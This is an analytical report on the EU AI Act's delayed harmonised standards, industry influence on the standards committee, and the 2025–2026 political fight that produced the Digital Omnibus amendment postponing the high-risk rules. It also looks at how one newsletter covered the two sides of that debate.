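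Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that a dispute over an existing international standard delayed the committee's work by more than a year. Large American companies wanted the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, as its standard on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. Some interviewees suspected that the large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to work at the international level.

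In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found other problems with their scope, their structure, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, the lead story in Uuk's issue #89 (3 November). According to CEN and CENELEC (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

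MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that several people in charge of individual AI standards wanted the consensus process back. CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry remained open to all and that the measures were temporary. The objectors had good reason to worry about the comments, because if a reviewer finds a fault during the enquiry and CEN and CENELEC correct it only in the next version, companies could meanwhile rely on the faulty version, unless the Commission catches the problem first.

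In February 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. The standards bodies aim to finish by the end of December 2026, and the Commission must then assess each standard. The Commission did not plan to write substitutes, known as common specifications, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Slow progress on the standards became the main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

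### Who sits on the standards committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in January 2025 that the technology industry dominates the committee. Uuk led #69 (20 January) with the claim. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others named in colleagues' posts. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

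Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its sample was incomplete, as the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and that it could not confirm every membership. There is also reason to expect bias in who lists their membership online, because consultants and corporate staff have more to gain from advertising such work than, for example, civil servants do. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such bias.

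The evidence is better for national committees, because some of them publish their members. According to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), companies and other corporate interests held 56% of the seats in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. These committees matter because national delegations vote on the standards, while the trade unions, consumer groups and other organisations with a guaranteed place do not. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

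The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. In their October 2025 statement, CEN and CENELEC said that the committee had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small firms, academics and NGOs.

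In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and defended this as natural for highly technical work. In February 2026 it instead cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, but outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the survey results, and "independents" could include consultants. The Commission had a stronger point about who leads the work. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

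Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman, who ruled on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she urged it to press the bodies for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The decision leaves open how far industry shapes the drafts, which outsiders cannot determine without a public list of members.

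### Guidelines on high-risk classification

A company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can tell whether it needs these standards. The fields in Annex III are broad, but the Act exempts some systems within them, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. For example, software that files job applications by date may be exempt from the heavier duties, but software that ranks the applicants will not be. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026.

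The Commission had gathered views in the summer of 2025 (#79) but missed the deadline. A spokesperson said it was still working through substantial feedback from the past month and would publish a draft in February (Uuk, #95, 3 February 2026). McNamara, who co-chairs Parliament's group monitoring the Act, called the delay "entirely unacceptable". The Commission missed the February date too. The Future of Life Institute's #103 reported that it was taking comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, 40 days before the high-risk rules would have applied under the original timetable.

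## Delay, simplify or keep to the timetable

In 2025 companies could see that the high-risk rules would start before the standards for them existed. The standards bodies' slides for the Council of the EU showed the rules starting in August 2026 and the first standards arriving in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Many companies and several governments asked the Commission to "stop the clock" by postponing the rules. Digital rights groups wanted to keep the original dates. The centre-right in the European Parliament later tried to go further than a delay by removing machinery and medical devices from the Act's direct scope.

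### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 European companies published an open letter to the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The letter, which now has 58 signatories, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties for GPAI models. The GPAI duties were a month away, but the code of practice was still unpublished.

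The signatories wanted the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules", so they meant to change the law as well as prepare for it. Some had a direct interest in the result. Mistral makes GPAI models, Personio sells HR software and Philips makes medical devices.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause in the parts of the Act that did not yet apply, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* noted. This inspired the Swedish founder Johannes Schildt to write his own letter, which close to 30 industry leaders supported, according to Sifted. Schildt's business partner Julia Elf said start-ups might move elsewhere and investors might avoid European companies because of the extra risk.

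In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European Digital SME Alliance made a narrower request on behalf of small firms. It wanted the high-risk rules to start no earlier than August 2027, and not until six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing AI) were working. By the alliance's count, 15 of 45 technical standards were out, one member state had a working sandbox and eight of 27 had named their market supervision authorities. Without these, the alliance argued, a small company must "guess at compliance and risk expensive failures, or freeze innovation". This argument is better than the company heads' because the alliance identified the obstacle and tied the end of the delay to its removal.

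Governments took up the idea too. In June 2025, Poland, which then chaired the Council, suggested stopping the clock. Denmark, which took over the chair in July, was still pushing for a pause that autumn, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

A draft position paper from Germany's digital ministry, which led #89 (3 November 2025), proposed one-year extensions for the high-risk rules. It also proposed a research exemption broad enough to include real-world testing, a review of the high-risk categories (particularly insurance), and an end to fundamental rights impact assessments for public bodies. The Social Democrats, the junior partner in Germany's coalition, had to approve the paper before it could become the government's position.

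### The case for keeping the dates

On 9 July 2025, six days after the company heads' letter, 43 organisations and nine individual experts published a reply, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), opposing "any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act". EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. The other signatories included Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC.

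The signatories mainly worried that once the law was reopened, the changes would go further than first intended. The Commission had called the changes it was considering "targeted", but the signatories pointed to its first simplification package of 2025, which had greatly weakened EU law on corporate sustainability. They were right about the scope, since the amendment that followed a year later runs to 41 pages and changes much more than dates.

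The signatories also argued that industry was "mainly responsible" for the late standards and so should not benefit from the delay. The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 on the standards committee gives this some support. The argument is weaker for small firms, most of which had no part in that dispute and would still have had to comply without the standards.

In May, #78 had led with an article by Uuk and the Estonian investor Sten Tamkivi, who argued that Europe would become more competitive by cutting actual bureaucracy, not by removing AI safeguards. Their argument concerns the content of the rules, so someone who accepts it could still favour a short delay. FLI was not among the 43 organisations that signed EDRi's letter. FLI had concentrated its lobbying on GPAI models, and in the summer of 2025 the duties for these models were due to apply much sooner than the high-risk rules.

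The member states disagreed about whether to postpone the Act. In a note dated 23 September, Denmark asked them whether the late standards could justify a pause, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The day before, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, had brought regulators, NGOs and some governments together to discuss the Act. At the meeting, even some governments that wanted to suspend the high-risk rules said a pause "should be limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended".

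### How the Commission changed course

The first sign of a change came in #72 (3 March 2025), which reported that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had confirmed that the Act would be part of a wider package on digital rules. She said the Commission would look at how to simplify compliance for smaller companies but planned no "big review". In early June, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, Virkkunen did not rule out delaying parts of the Act if the supporting documents came too late.

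A month later the Commission appeared to rule out a delay, when Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Uuk opened #81 with this statement. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* linked it to the Commission's legal duty to keep to the deadlines, which only Parliament and the Council can change. Regnier's statement held for the next deadline, since the GPAI duties began on 2 August as planned.

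It did not hold for the high-risk rules. By #84 (19 August), Virkkunen had indicated that the Commission would decide on a pause by the end of the month. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a Commission official told MEPs on 22 September that there would be no "overall moratorium", which left room for a partial one. #87 (1 October) covered the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws, part of a plan to cut administrative work by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. By #90 (17 November), Uuk was reporting that the Commission was likely to propose a year's delay.

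Two days later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready for Annex III uses, and twelve months after for regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products at the latest.

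This trigger was close to what the small firms had asked for, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* that governments found it unpredictable and lacking clear criteria, and wanted national authorities to have more say. Some asked what would happen if the standards were still missing on the later dates, or if the amendment did not pass before August 2026.

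### From proposal to law

Parliament dropped the trigger and made the Commission's two latest possible dates fixed. Its committees backed this version of the delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, as the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported on 24 March 2026 (#98). The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (#99).

The harder dispute was over products. In late April, negotiators from Parliament and the Council met for what was meant to be the final trilogue, the three-way talks in which the EU institutions settle a law, but they left after several hours without a deal. According to two reports summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* (4 May), the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted makers of products such as machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' safety laws instead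 of the AI Act. Several member states and the centre-left refused.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The case for his position is that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws, and complete two sets of paperwork, for the same machine. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, disagreed. The day before the talks, their parliamentary group warned its European colleagues in a letter titled "VERY URGENT!" that the change would create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and help foreign companies more than European ones.

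The negotiators had little time left, because without a deal the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August. They reached a provisional agreement in May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the August date.

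### What the amendment changed

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats machinery separately from the other products in dispute. It moves machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies mostly through other laws. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Medical devices stay directly under the Act. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases in which a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping duties. The centre-right therefore won on machinery and may get lighter duties on medical devices, depending on what the Commission decides next year.

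The recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, contain both sides of the argument. According to one, the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. According to another, however, the Act and the machinery regulation "might lead to overlaps".

Three other changes affect many more companies:

- **Marking AI-generated content.** Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Parliament had wanted 2 November. Newer systems had no extra time.
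- **AI literacy.** The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to drop this duty and have itself and the member states promote AI literacy instead, according to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*. The final law keeps a weaker duty, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.
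- **"Nudifier" apps.** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

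The amendment also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to set up their regulatory sandboxes, as the Future of Life Institute reported in #103.

### A hiring tool and a medical device

The AI Act classes software for sorting CVs as high-risk because hiring is listed in Annex III. It also classes an AI medical device that needs an independent safety assessment as high-risk, because EU device law is listed in Annex I.

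| | CV-screening tool | AI medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | Twelve months after the confirmation, or 2 August 2028 if earlier |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Suppose the Commission's trigger had become law and the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready. The CV tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and the medical device from 1 March 2028. Under the final law, both companies have longer and know the date in advance, but they get no further extension if the standards are late again.

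The dates also matter because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2024 Act already had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to bring Annex III systems to market under it. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a few years, depending on how regulators interpret "significant".

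### The evidence on standards, costs and protection

Companies can legally comply without standards, but the small firms say they cannot afford to. Their claim is plausible, and the legislators accepted a version of it. The legislators also cited delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements, which no company could have done for itself.

This supports a delay for high-risk systems but gives little support to the company heads' request to pause the GPAI duties. The code of practice came out a week after their letter, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing it by August.

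A fixed date does not guarantee that the standards will be ready in time. To give small firms the six months they asked for, the Commission would have to assess the standards and cite them in the Official Journal by about 2 June 2027. That is five months after the standards bodies' target for finishing them. The amendment's recitals say only that the Commission should have support in place "in due time".

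There is less evidence on costs. The recitals warn that keeping the old dates risked "a significant increase in implementation costs" but give no figure. The debate itself also did harm. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that August, in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, that it had left companies in a "regulatory limbo" and given the Act's opponents an opening to lobby for changes. For the next year, the maker of a CV-screening tool had to either prepare for a date that might move or assume that it would. Those who assumed a delay were right, which gives companies a reason to wait before the next deadline too. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe also warned that the debate was a "vicious circle" that could lead member states to delay.

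Supporters of the delay made the broader claim that the Act holds back European AI. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund, whose report Uuk summarised in #99, pointed out that the Act is unlikely to explain Europe's lag, since many of its provisions had not taken effect. They named divided capital markets, energy costs and access to computing power among the obstacles. That is a good reply to anyone who blames the Act for Europe's current position, but it doesn't answer Elf's point about what start-ups and investors will do once the rules apply.

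The amendment's critics disagree about whether it weakens protection. Amnesty International, also in #99, called the Commission's wider digital proposals an unprecedented rollback of protections and objected particularly to the exemption for older products. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time.

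The text supports Raposo on the content of the rules, because the core duties for a hiring tool are much the same as in 2024. The amendment weakens protection more by delaying the duties than by changing them. If a biased tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the tool's maker does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. The "nudifier" ban, however, is a clear gain in protection, and companies had to follow it within months.

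### Whose arguments the newsletter summarised

Four complete issues, #84, #99, #101 and #103, give a rough measure of the newsletter's balance. They list 16 items under "Analyses". Six of these bear on whether to delay or loosen the Act, and none of the six argues for doing so.

Three pieces covered in the newsletter firmly oppose weakening the Act. In issue #84, Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School wrote that Europe must withstand the pressure to abandon regulation. In the same issue, Sarah Chander and Caterina Rodelli, from two rights groups, urged civil society to resist the erosion of the Act's protections. Amnesty's criticism appeared in #99.

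The other three, including the German Marshall Fund's report, are milder. Another, by the AI Standards Lab, accepted the aim of reducing paperwork but preferred the Council's approach of keeping the existing product rules. Thirty-five organisations and researchers complained in #101 that discussion of the Omnibus had been confined to a small group, mostly from industry.

Supporters of delay or cuts appear in the official news instead, in four items on the German ministry and Kristersson, Parliament's vote, the failed trilogue, and Merz's dispute with the Social Democrats. These items report what politicians wanted but little of their reasoning. The four issues mention that Merz compared the rules to a corset, for example, but not which duties he thought manufacturers would have to meet twice.

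In the four issues, the newsletter reported the demand for delay mainly as political news, but set out the arguments of those who opposed loosening the Act at length. Four issues are a small sample, and others gave critics of the Act more room. Issue #89 led with Germany's detailed requests, and #96 covered industry groups that thought the Omnibus did not go far enough.
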